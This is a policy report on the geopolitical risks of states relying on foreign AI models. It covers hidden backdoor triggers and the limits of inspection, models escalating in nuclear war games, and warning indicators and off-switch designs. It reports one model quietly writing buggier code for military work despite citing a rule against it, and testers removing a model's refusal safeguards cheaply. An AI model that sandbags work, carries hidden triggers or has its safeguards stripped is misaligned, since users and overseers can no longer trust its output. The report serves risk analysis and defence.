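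DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the largest model in the experiment, and nobody can be sure that the pattern holds at that size. Commercial developers also filter their data and train models further before release. But if the result does hold for bigger models, buying from an ally gives less protection than it seems to, because a third state could plant a trigger in the ally's model without the ally's help.

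Inspectors can look for triggers by trying many inputs and watching the output, or by examining the model's internal activity. The second approach has progressed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that compares the internal activity of two models and picks out patterns found in only one of them. In DeepSeek-R1 and in Alibaba's Qwen3, the method located a pattern associated with Chinese government positions. The paper then measures how that pattern affects answers to 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and press freedom.

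The method is useful because it did not need a list of suspect words to start. But censorship affects a model's answers on dozens of subjects, and newspapers had reported it before anyone looked inside the model. An unsuspected trigger that responds to one phrase leaves much less evidence. CrowdStrike admits that the political biases it tested for were fairly easy to anticipate and therefore to prove.

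Trying inputs blindly is also unlikely to find a trigger. If the trigger were three words in a particular order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities. A tester checking a thousand a second would need about 32 years to try them all.

Booz Allen recommends reading a model's written reasoning when the developer makes it available. Its researchers saw one model, MiniMax M2.5, quote a rule against military work in its reasoning and then write the code anyway, with more bugs than usual. Someone who read only the polite final answer would not have known the rule had come up. Reading the reasoning helps detect policies that a model spells out, but it can't be relied on to reveal a trigger that leaves no trace there.

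An inspector can therefore confirm a suspicion about a model, and can sometimes discover a broad bias that nobody had described, but neither result shows that the model has no trigger. So for the recipient, limiting what a model can do on its own matters more than a clean inspection report.

### Chinese models in American products

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compared this to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment across rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argued that models will be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

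The report's case studies, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), support that argument. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Cursor customers who believed they had avoided Chinese models could therefore have been using one to write software.

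One of the committees' five findings is that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They cite research on models writing insecure code in response to politically sensitive prompts, but the companies in the case studies mostly use the models for customer service, programming and taking inventory. A topic such as Tibet is unlikely to come up when a chatbot helps someone change a booking. The concern is stronger for Cursor, whose customers may include people writing software for an American agency.

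The Huawei comparison also has limits. When a downloaded model runs entirely on American computers, as Airbnb's does, its maker can't switch it off or see the requests. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, which is much easier than removing radio equipment from thousands of towers.

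The committees are also concerned about a risk that exists regardless of who made the model. According to Bot Mutiny, the report describes how testers weakened the safeguards of the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu for about $4,400. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. NIST considers it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. Anyone hostile to the United States can use such a model, whether or not Beijing wants them to. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, similarly says that dependence on Chinese systems in general, and security flaws in them, create risks "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

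*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and systematically testing those that remain in use. Efforts to test Chinese models have been slow so far. A former US diplomat wrote for Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stalled inside the government. Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023, did not assess a Chinese model on its own until 2026, when it examined Kimi K3.

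### Advice in a crisis

Officials may also ask a model what to do when a rivalry turns dangerous. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The scenarios included tests of an alliance's credibility, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and threats to a government's survival.

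Each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be a bluff. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and notified only that player.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly.

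Twelve of the games had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose for good. The deadline greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. In the table, escalation runs up to 1,000, which is all-out nuclear war, and the use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2: median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
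| GPT-5.2: games with tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

GPT-5.2's opponents wrongly concluded that its main fault was passivity, as would anyone who had watched it only in games without a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, often doing less than it had threatened, and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth. Gemini had noticed the empty threats and predicted a conventional offensive.

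Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. A government fighting for survival, for example, might escalate without any deadline. Either way, GPT-5.2's behavior in one kind of crisis would have been a poor guide for a buyer trying to predict its behavior in another.

A model's advice can also depend on which country it is advising. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, asked models to recommend actions in foreign-policy scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the others. The models often recommended less escalation and less intervention to countries such as China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Some of that difference could be reasonable, since countries differ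 in strength and allies, but the benchmark treats it as a bias to correct before anyone uses such models for national security. A model that recommends bolder action to one side than to the other is a particular problem for a state that has just changed sides.

The models may rarely back down because of their training data. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found little de-escalation even in neutral scenarios, except from GPT-4, whereas people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. It suggests that scholars of international relations write more about how states escalate than about how they de-escalate, and that the models picked up this imbalance from their work. Nobody has yet tested that explanation. Payne cites a separate study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which the models were again more aggressive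 than people, in this case national security experts, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Newer models have replaced all of those in these tests. Models differ so much that the old results are a weak guide to how a new one would behave, so a defence ministry would have to rerun the games on the model it meant to use.

A more basic objection is that simulations like these do not show what officials would do. Payne's games had winners, and a model that treats the exercise as a game has a strong incentive to risk a simulated nuclear strike in the last turn. A president would face real consequences, possibly including his own death. The models in the games also gave the orders, while in practice a model would at most draft options for officials, who could ignore them as governments have ignored other advice for decades.

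Payne's games provide evidence about the model's advice, although the objection is right about officials and Payne's percentages don't estimate the chance of nuclear war. A deadline that changes the model's advice also leaves people less time to notice the change. An official with a week to decide can compare the model's options with those of his staff, but one with twenty minutes may see only the model's options, and he may not think of a concession if the model never lists one.

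### Testing before the politics changes

If a model makes no errors in 1,000 test cases, its user can be 95% confident that the error rate on cases of the same kind is below about 0.3%. If those cases were all peacetime flights by friendly aircraft that answer the radio, the result doesn't show how often the model will make errors on aircraft that hide.

The recipient can test in advance how the model responds to some political changes. It could write 50 crisis briefings and give each to the model with four different opponents, in two languages, with and without a deadline. That makes 800 versions, or 4,000 runs if it repeats each one five times. The runs would show whether the advice becomes more aggressive when only the opponent's name changes, which the recipient could otherwise learn only in a crisis.

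Testing a prompt once is unreliable because a model can answer the same request well one time and badly the next. Booz Allen reports that most companies' acceptance tests try each variation of a prompt only once. A tester would need about 410 answers under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one CrowdStrike found, from 19% to 27.2%. The tester would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed a hosted model.

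Such tests cover only changes that someone has thought of, so they will miss a trigger nobody guessed and can't reproduce tactics an enemy has not yet invented. Tests involving aircraft also need correct labels, which do not exist until the new enemy starts flying. The first labels will have to come from people who can tell from a radar screen what an aircraft is doing, and the recipient dismissed most of these people when it bought the model.

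## Choosing warning signs and what they should trigger

The recipient in the air-surveillance example can test its model on imagined crises, but it can't use those tests to tell when a real one is coming. For that, it needs signs that one of its political assumptions is starting to fail, early enough for someone to act.

### How intelligence services build indicators

Intelligence services call such signs indicators. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook for analysts, presents techniques such as tracking indicators as a remedy for incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. *Indicators or Signposts of Change* summarises this technique. Analysts take several possible futures, list the events and statements they would expect to see before each one, and review the lists regularly. Colleagues who disagree about an ally can then argue over a shared list instead of each other's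 judgment.

For a deployment, the method comes down to four steps:

1. State the feared event precisely, for example "the ally's government makes the company stop serving us before the contract ends".
2. List what has to happen first. The ally's government needs a legal power, a reason to use it, and a company that can tell which account is the recipient's.
3. For each of these, choose a sign that the recipient can observe, such as a draft rule in the ally's official gazette.
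4. Decide beforehand who acts on the sign, and how.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Early in 2026, a careful analyst might have listed the pending bill on remote access as a prerequisite. But the Commerce Department issued its June order without waiting for the bill, so anyone watching Congress would have felt safe until that day.

A sign is also useless if it appears only once the feared event has begun, as the CIA learned after failing to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis Mid-1977* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979), a post-mortem for the agency, traced much of the failure to the beliefs that the Shah would use force if things became serious and that his opponents would split. Almost nothing short of a crisis that shook the regime could have disproved either belief. When the Shah held back, analysts took his restraint as evidence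 that things were not yet serious. The recipient's belief that its ally would never cut it off is similarly hard to disprove, because every ordinary day of service seems to confirm it.

Devlin and Jervis recommended that analysts make explicit predictions. Evidence against analysts' view of Iran had arrived in small pieces over many months, and they failed to notice that things they would have thought impossible a year earlier were happening. An official who writes down in January what would surprise him by June can later compare events with what he wrote.

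Nobody knows how much these techniques help. RAND found that US intelligence agencies strongly encouraged structured techniques but had made little effort to check whether they improved analysis. The case for indicators is that they take little work and make reasoning visible.

### Signs for each route

The signs that a supplier may restrict access are mostly legal and commercial. Its government might propose new export-control powers or use existing ones against another customer. The company might ask for a contract clause letting it suspend service on official orders, or start recording users' nationalities. These signs show that a cut-off has become easier, but not that anyone intends one. They may also come too late, since the June 2026 order took effect the day it was issued.

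To judge whether the recipient might change sides or collapse, the supplier's government would watch for strikes, unrest, purges of officers and new arms partners. A new arms partner is a fairly reliable sign because weapons deals take years and are hard to hide. A purge is ambiguous because it may prevent a coup or provoke one. Mood matters too. In hindsight, Devlin and Jervis found a pattern in reports from people who had met the Shah in 1978: a forceful ruler had become depressed and uncertain, and his supporters were confused. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, from the US Military Academy at West Point, similarly recommends giving more weight to morale in future assessments of partner armies.

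For a third state, the clearest signs are explicit threats and reconnaissance, such as drones near a data centre, survey ships above a cable, or repeated attempts to log in to staff accounts. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to automate part of this work, in which a language model predicts cyber incidents from retrieved documents about matters such as a country's conflicts. Threats can come very late, as Iran's did only a day before the April 2026 strike on Amazon in Bahrain. The absence of threats is also no evidence against spying.

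### Broad measures of political closeness and risk

Political scientists often measure how close two governments are by how often they vote the same way in the UN General Assembly. Most of these votes take place between September and December, so the measure changes about once a year. The Shah's diplomats cast Iran's votes in autumn 1978, and the next main session opened seven months after the revolution, so the measure could not reflect the new government's positions until then. The measure failed in Afghanistan and Myanmar because the UN left both seats with diplomats of the governments overthrown in 2021. Voting similarity can reveal a slow drift over a decade, but it shows sudden reversals late or not at all.

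The economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello built a widely used index of geopolitical risk from the share of newspaper articles that discuss wars, terrorism and international tension. The index jumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which few newspapers had predicted. They also publish separate series for threats and acts. The threats series can rise before a war that governments prepare for in public, as it did before the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

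Newspapers also cover some places far more than others. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared English-language news with records of political violence and protest in 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026. It found 63.9 articles per recorded event in Israel and 0.29 in Myanmar. A recipient in a region that gets little coverage could come close to civil war without changing an index based on such newspapers. Both measures can help the recipient estimate its yearly risks, but neither is specific or fast enough to trigger action.

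### False alarms

Suppose a reversal has a 2% chance of happening this year. A certain sign appears before 80% of reversals, but also in 10% of quiet years. In 1,000 such years, the counts would be:

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Quiet year | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The sign appears in 114 years, and a reversal follows in 16 of them, or 14%. That is seven times the risk before the sign is taken into account, but about 86% of the sign's appearances are still false alarms. If the sign doesn't appear, the risk falls to about 0.5%. In ten years without a reversal, the recipient has a 65% chance of seeing the sign at least once, so if it abandoned the model whenever the sign appeared, it would probably end a sound deployment for nothing.

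A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it prevents multiplied by the chance of that loss. Suppose losing the model without preparation would cost the recipient $100 million, and a precaution would halve this. If the chance of losing the model is 14%, the precaution is worth up to $7 million. A week's rehearsal without the model would cost far less than that, while cancelling the contract and buying another system would cost far more.

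A second sign that is equally reliable and independent of the first would raise the chance to 57%, which could justify leaving. But signs are seldom independent. A trade quarrel may produce both an angry speech and a draft export rule, even if no cut-off follows. If the second sign appears in half of the quiet years that have the first, seeing both raises the chance only to about 21%.

The 80% and 10% are invented, and real signs can be much less accurate. Nemkova tested a simple statistical model that used eleven measures of recent violence to predict whether deaths in a conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. Her figures imply that it caught 78 of 132 escalations and raised 178 false alarms in 528 other cases. A warning from a sign this accurate would raise an estimated risk of 2% to only about 3.5%.

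To find out how reliable a warning sign is, the recipient has to count the years when it appeared and nothing happened, and few organisations do. Devlin and Jervis pointed out that agencies hold post-mortems when they miss a disaster but rarely when they predict one that doesn't happen. Agencies might therefore conclude that they are always too complacent, even though they may also have wrongly predicted the fall of many governments. Devlin and Jervis suspected that the people who were right about the Shah in 1978 had also predicted his downfall before.

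Fear of false alarms can also keep people quiet. A CIA paper on anticipating surprises lists reasons analysts hesitate to warn, including fear of crying wolf, upsetting the consensus and annoying superiors. A trigger agreed beforehand makes warning easier because the officer can follow a rule instead of staking their reputation on a prediction.

### Warning time and exit time

Exit time is how long a party needs to safely replace, disable or erase a deployment. A warning allows a full exit only if it comes before the reversal by at least the exit time plus the time needed to decide.

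In Iran, warning signs were visible thirteen months before the revolutionaries took power. An extract from the House Intelligence Committee's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978* shows that on 14 January 1978 a daily government summary noted growing restiveness. Two weeks later, the summary reported that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963.

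Official forecasts stayed optimistic much longer. *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019) cites a State Department report from two years before the Shah fled that predicted "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s". *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* (Lim) quotes the CIA's view in August 1978 that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation". According to Devlin and Jervis, CIA analysts wrote no paper between mid-1977 and November 1978 that was mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown.

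Their readers had not been asking either. UPI's *Pointing the Finger* (1979) quotes an analyst who told a House panel that until recently "you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran". The CIA's *Meeting with Dr. Brzezinski, 27 October 1978* (1978) records President Carter's national security adviser asking, less than three months before the Shah left the country, who the various opposition groups were.

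In Afghanistan, the agencies expected the government to lose but misjudged how soon. According to OODA Loop, four of them completed nearly two dozen assessments between spring 2020 and July 2021, and none predicted how fast the Taliban would take over. On 12 August 2021, *Kabul could soon fall to Taliban* (Martinez, 2021) reported a new US military analysis that the capital could fall in 90 days, but it fell three days later.

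| Date | Forecast | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| September 1978 | Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA): the Shah will probably stay in power for ten years | About 5 months |
| Late September 1978 | State Department draft: no immediate danger, but his survival over 18 to 24 months is in doubt | 4½ months |
| Early November 1978 | CIA: the Shah might fall | 3 months |
| 17 May 2021 | CIA: the Afghan government will fall by the end of the year | 90 days |
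| July 2021 | DIA: the government will hold Kabul | Weeks |
| 12 August 2021 | US military: Kabul could fall in 90 days | 3 days |

The CIA's forecast of May 2021 was correct, but a few weeks later the agency extended the period to two years. Most of the other wrong forecasts also gave the governments too much time, partly because both governments fell. Forecasts for governments that survived would include some that were too gloomy. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said that estimates of how soon Afghanistan might collapse after the US withdrawal had ranged from weeks to years, but that nothing he had seen pointed to a collapse in 11 days (CBS News).

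Governments also use up warning time. After a request on 12 September 1978 for a paper on the Shah's short-term prospects, the CIA's analysts took a week to decide that someone should write it, and the State Department took another ten days to draft it. By July 2021, intelligence reports on Afghanistan had become more pessimistic, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Reports warned of Afghan defeat*, while President Biden was telling the public that the Afghan government was unlikely to fall.

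Suppose the recipient needs 18 months to leave its model: six to choose a replacement, six to connect and test it, and six to train new analysts. The CIA reached its conclusion in November 1978, three months before the revolutionaries won, and the estimate of 12 August 2021 came three days before Kabul fell. Even a warning based on the restiveness that officials noted in January 1978 would have come five months too late.

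Earlier signs exist, but they are weaker. Many governments survive unrest, so unrest in January could not have justified an 18-month project to replace a working system. By the time the evidence was strong enough, it was too late to finish the project. If exit takes longer than any likely warning period, monitoring alone can't protect the recipient, who has to shorten the exit or reduce the possible loss before any sign appears.

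Monitoring is still useful for responses that take hours or days, such as putting more officers on radar watch or stopping the upload of sensitive messages. Three days may be enough to erase a database of informants, if someone on site has the password and the authority to do it.

### How well people and AI systems predict political breaks

Better forecasts would give earlier warning. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that, on average, they did little better than simple rules such as assuming nothing would change. He later found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently much better than others.

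AI systems have now roughly caught up with such people on ordinary forecasting questions. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time. In the newest comparison, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

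In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion about another test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing constantly improving models with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

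On half of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters could see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had copied that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. Such a market is unlikely to exist for whether a particular ally will cut off a particular contract.

These scores are averages over many kinds of questions, so a good score shows little about skill at forecasting rare political breaks. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons, but the recipient needs to look a year or more ahead. Skill at forecasting rare events also takes a long time to measure. If events that a forecaster rates at 2% really happen 4% of the time, a tester would need about 480 resolved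 questions to have an 80% chance of noticing the error.

AI models have had mixed results in tests on conflicts. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave models the news available at 11 moments in the first days of the 2026 Iran war, which began after the models' training had ended. Some models expected escalation before the fighting started. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among many parties, which the recipient most needs to read. In Nemkova's study, Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in every case from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o never predicted it in the four most-covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

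The recipient would also want to know what its ally would do if there were a coup. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts still considered AI systems worse than the top superforecasters at such "if X, then Y" questions.

AI forecasts are still useful because they are cheap enough for the recipient to put the same questions to several systems every week and look into any large change. The recipient should avoid asking its supplier's model whether the supplier can be trusted, since the question would pass through the supplier's computers.

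### A trigger table for the air-surveillance model

Chatham House, a British research institute, advises companies to set up a permanent team for geopolitical risk, rehearse a sudden "tech decoupling", and agree with governments beforehand on who is responsible for what in a crisis. The recipient can write its own one-page version. Early actions should be cheap and look routine, because an ally that discovers secret preparations to leave may start to doubt the recipient's loyalty.

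Thresholds should allow for chance. If a model that is right 95% of the time is tested each week on a new set of 100 past radar tracks, it will score below 90 about once in 87 weeks, so the threshold in the table is two low scores in a row. The ally's defence attaché, a military officer at its embassy, is responsible for the coup warning sign because one of the recipient's own officers might be part of the plot. All the thresholds are illustrative.

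| Sign | Threshold | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New export-control power in the ally's country | A published draft that could cover hosted models | Get legal advice within five days; rehearse a week without the model | Contract manager |
| Ally restricts another foreign customer | One confirmed case | Stop uploading the most sensitive messages; call back former analysts | Head of air surveillance |
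| Unexplained drop in accuracy | Below 90 of 100 test tracks, two weeks running | Have officers check every "friendly" label; question the company | Head of air surveillance |
| Purge or mutiny in the recipient's army | Dismissal of the chief of staff, or one unit refusing orders | Ask the company to block new accounts and bulk downloads | Ally's defence attaché |
| Third state threatens the data centre or cables | One official threat, or reconnaissance on two days in a week | Put extra officers on radar watch at once, without waiting for approval | Duty commander |
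| Forecasts of a cut-off within a year | Average of three systems above 10% for a month | Invite bids for a replacement | Defence minister |
| Signs with separate causes | Two within three months | Begin moving work off the model | Defence minister |

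## Limiting the damage, and what the safeguards cost

Most of the actions in a trigger table work only if someone has prepared for them. The recipient can't move its air surveillance to a replacement that nobody has connected, or call back analysts it has lost touch with. Preparation costs money every year, including years when nothing happens. Some preparations also make one party safer but leave another worse off.

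### Who holds the off switch

A supplier that fears a coup in the recipient's country will want to be able to disable the system remotely, but the recipient will want to make that impossible if it fears an election in the supplier's country.

| Who can stop the system | If the recipient changes sides or falls | If the supplier turns hostile |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier alone | The supplier stops it | The recipient loses it |
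| The recipient alone | The new rulers keep it | The recipient keeps it |
| Either of them | The supplier stops it | The recipient loses it |
| Only both together | The new rulers refuse and keep it | The recipient refuses and keeps it |

None of these arrangements protects both governments. In each crisis, one government wants the system off and the other wants it on. The crises differ only in which government has broken its commitments, and engineers can't build a switch that detects this difference.

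A supplier can also keep some control without having an off switch. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how France sold India Rafale fighters but kept the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment. India therefore needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons.

Joint control with a third keyholder can do better than the four arrangements in the table. Suppose the model runs on sealed hardware in the recipient's country, and engineers split its key into three parts, any two of which can unlock it. The supplier, the recipient and a neutral state each hold one part. If the supplier turns hostile, the recipient and the neutral state can keep the model running. If rebels overthrow the recipient's government, the supplier and the neutral state can withhold their parts at the next restart.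 This protects both governments as long as the neutral state judges fairly, but its own alliances may change too. The scheme also fails if someone extracts an unlocked copy from the hardware. It is pointless for a model in the supplier's own data centre, because the supplier can turn off the servers.

A notice period is simpler. The recipient needs 18 months to replace its model, so 18 months' notice would protect it fully, but the supplier might have to serve a hostile government for that long. Ninety days' notice would be easier for a supplier to accept and would give the recipient time to bring in a temporary substitute.

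### Location checks on exported chips

The same conflict has arisen over American proposals to track exported AI chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had compared ways of locating chips.

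The most promising method times a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip in Beijing, nearly 6,000 kilometres away, would need about 60 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so to fake the chip's location he would have to steal its secret key and have a machine near Abu Dhabi answer in its place.

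CSET judged that only signal timing and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It ruled out video inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning, among others. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. Feldgoise still sees serious limits to signal timing and recommends inspections as a supplement.

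The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks. In March 2026 a House committee passed a version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that lets the Commerce Department choose among audits, signal timing and other methods and gives it up to a year to impose them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

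The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that by 9 December 2026 the annual defence bill before Congress included language from the act.

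Location checks can expose smuggling, but they offer little protection if a recipient changes sides. If a hostile government took over the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, every chip would still report its approved location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly notes that a chip in Singapore could be used remotely by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China.

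Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. Washington would have an off switch because it could refuse the licence. This would protect the United States if a partner's government fell, but would also expose every foreign owner to a change of government in Washington.

China reacted while location checks were still a proposal. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip intended for the Chinese market (Fortune, 2025). The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It also claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely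 was mature. Nvidia denied having any backdoors.

The Chinese government's statement is weak evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, because the government may have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. But its suspicion was understandable. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said he wanted China to stay "addicted" to American technology. The bill also allows mechanisms in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, and manufacturers can sometimes change firmware after a sale.

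CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. If the controls drive customers to Chinese chips, Washington will be able to disable only chips that those customers no longer buy, and it will lose the leverage it now gets from controlling future deliveries.

### What each safeguard protects against

Most other safeguards don't need the supplier's agreement. The recipient can adopt several of them together.

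| Safeguard | Protects against | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run at home | Cut-off; supplier reading the requests | Chips, engineers, a somewhat older model | Missile attack; chip shortage; hidden trigger |
| Tested fallback | Sudden loss of the main system | Staff and regular drills | It depends on something the main system also needs |
| Several suppliers | One company's failure or refusal | Testing everything more than once | One government controls them all |
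| Work spread across countries | Local attack; one government's orders | Spare capacity, more legal work | More places where someone can seize or read data |
| Less data, rehearsed deletion | Records passing to new rulers | Lost services; deletion by mistake | Forgotten copies |
| Joint control | One side acting alone | Special hardware, slower decisions | A keyholder gives in to pressure |
| Contract or treaty guarantee | Cut-offs for convenience | Concessions in return | A government overrides it |

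**Open-weight models.** A recipient that runs an open-weight model at home gives up little in quality. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so a recipient that refuses to run a Chinese model, for example for fear of hidden triggers, gives up about another three months. The gap between open-weight and closed models can be wider for particular skills. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

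The gap will stay this small only if companies keep publishing their models. If they stopped, the recipient would keep its copy but fall further behind as long as the closed models kept improving.

Gupta objects that most "sovereign" AI runs on foreign chips. India has installed more than 38,000 AI processors, all foreign, and South Korea's national model project leases Nvidia chips. This is a fair criticism of the word "sovereign", but Gupta underrates what these countries gain. The supplier's government can cut off a hosted model within hours, whereas chips already installed would take years to wear out under an embargo.

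An 18-day outage would leave the recipient's duty officers with 2,880 unassessed reports. If a small fallback model on the recipient's own servers could assess another 100 a day, the backlog would fall to 1,080. The fallback needs its own login system, its own staff and current data, or the failure that stops the main model may stop it too. Switching the main model off for a week each year would reveal most of the dependencies the two models share.

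**Several suppliers.** Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2% chance a year of cutting the recipient off. If the cut-offs are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04%, or 0.4% over ten years. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared government whose orders would cut off both at once, the chance rises to about 1% a year, or nearly 10% over ten years. A second supplier therefore helps much more if it is in another country. But Gupta notes that nearly all providers of the most advanced models are in one or two countries, so a supplier elsewhere will usually offer a weaker model.

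Spreading work across several countries keeps it running when one data centre is lost, but it makes secrets harder to keep. If each copy of a database has a 1% chance a year of falling into hostile hands, the chance that at least one of three independent copies does so is nearly 3% a year. The recipient could spread the radar archive widely and keep the list of informants in one place.

The cloud provider's nationality matters as much as the data's location. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it, so moving files from Virginia to Frankfurt doesn't help if the same company keeps them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google now sell "sovereign" clouds to reassure European customers, but a critique in Lawfare calls these offers disingenuous. CyberScoop's *No, it's not ‘unnecessarily burdensome’ to control your own data* argues that encryption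 lets data cross borders while its owner stays in control. This works for stored files if only the customer has the key, but a hosted model still needs unencrypted text.

Gupta also wants companies to put civilian and military AI work in separate legal entities and buildings. This would have made it easier to argue that a bank's servers in the Gulf were not a lawful target, but it would also make the military building easier to identify.

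**Data minimisation and deletion.** A government that records only the data it needs has less to lose control of, and it can prepare to delete that data quickly. Overwriting a 20-terabyte disk at 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours. If the disk has been encrypted from the start, officials can instead destroy the short encryption key, which takes seconds and leaves the data unreadable.

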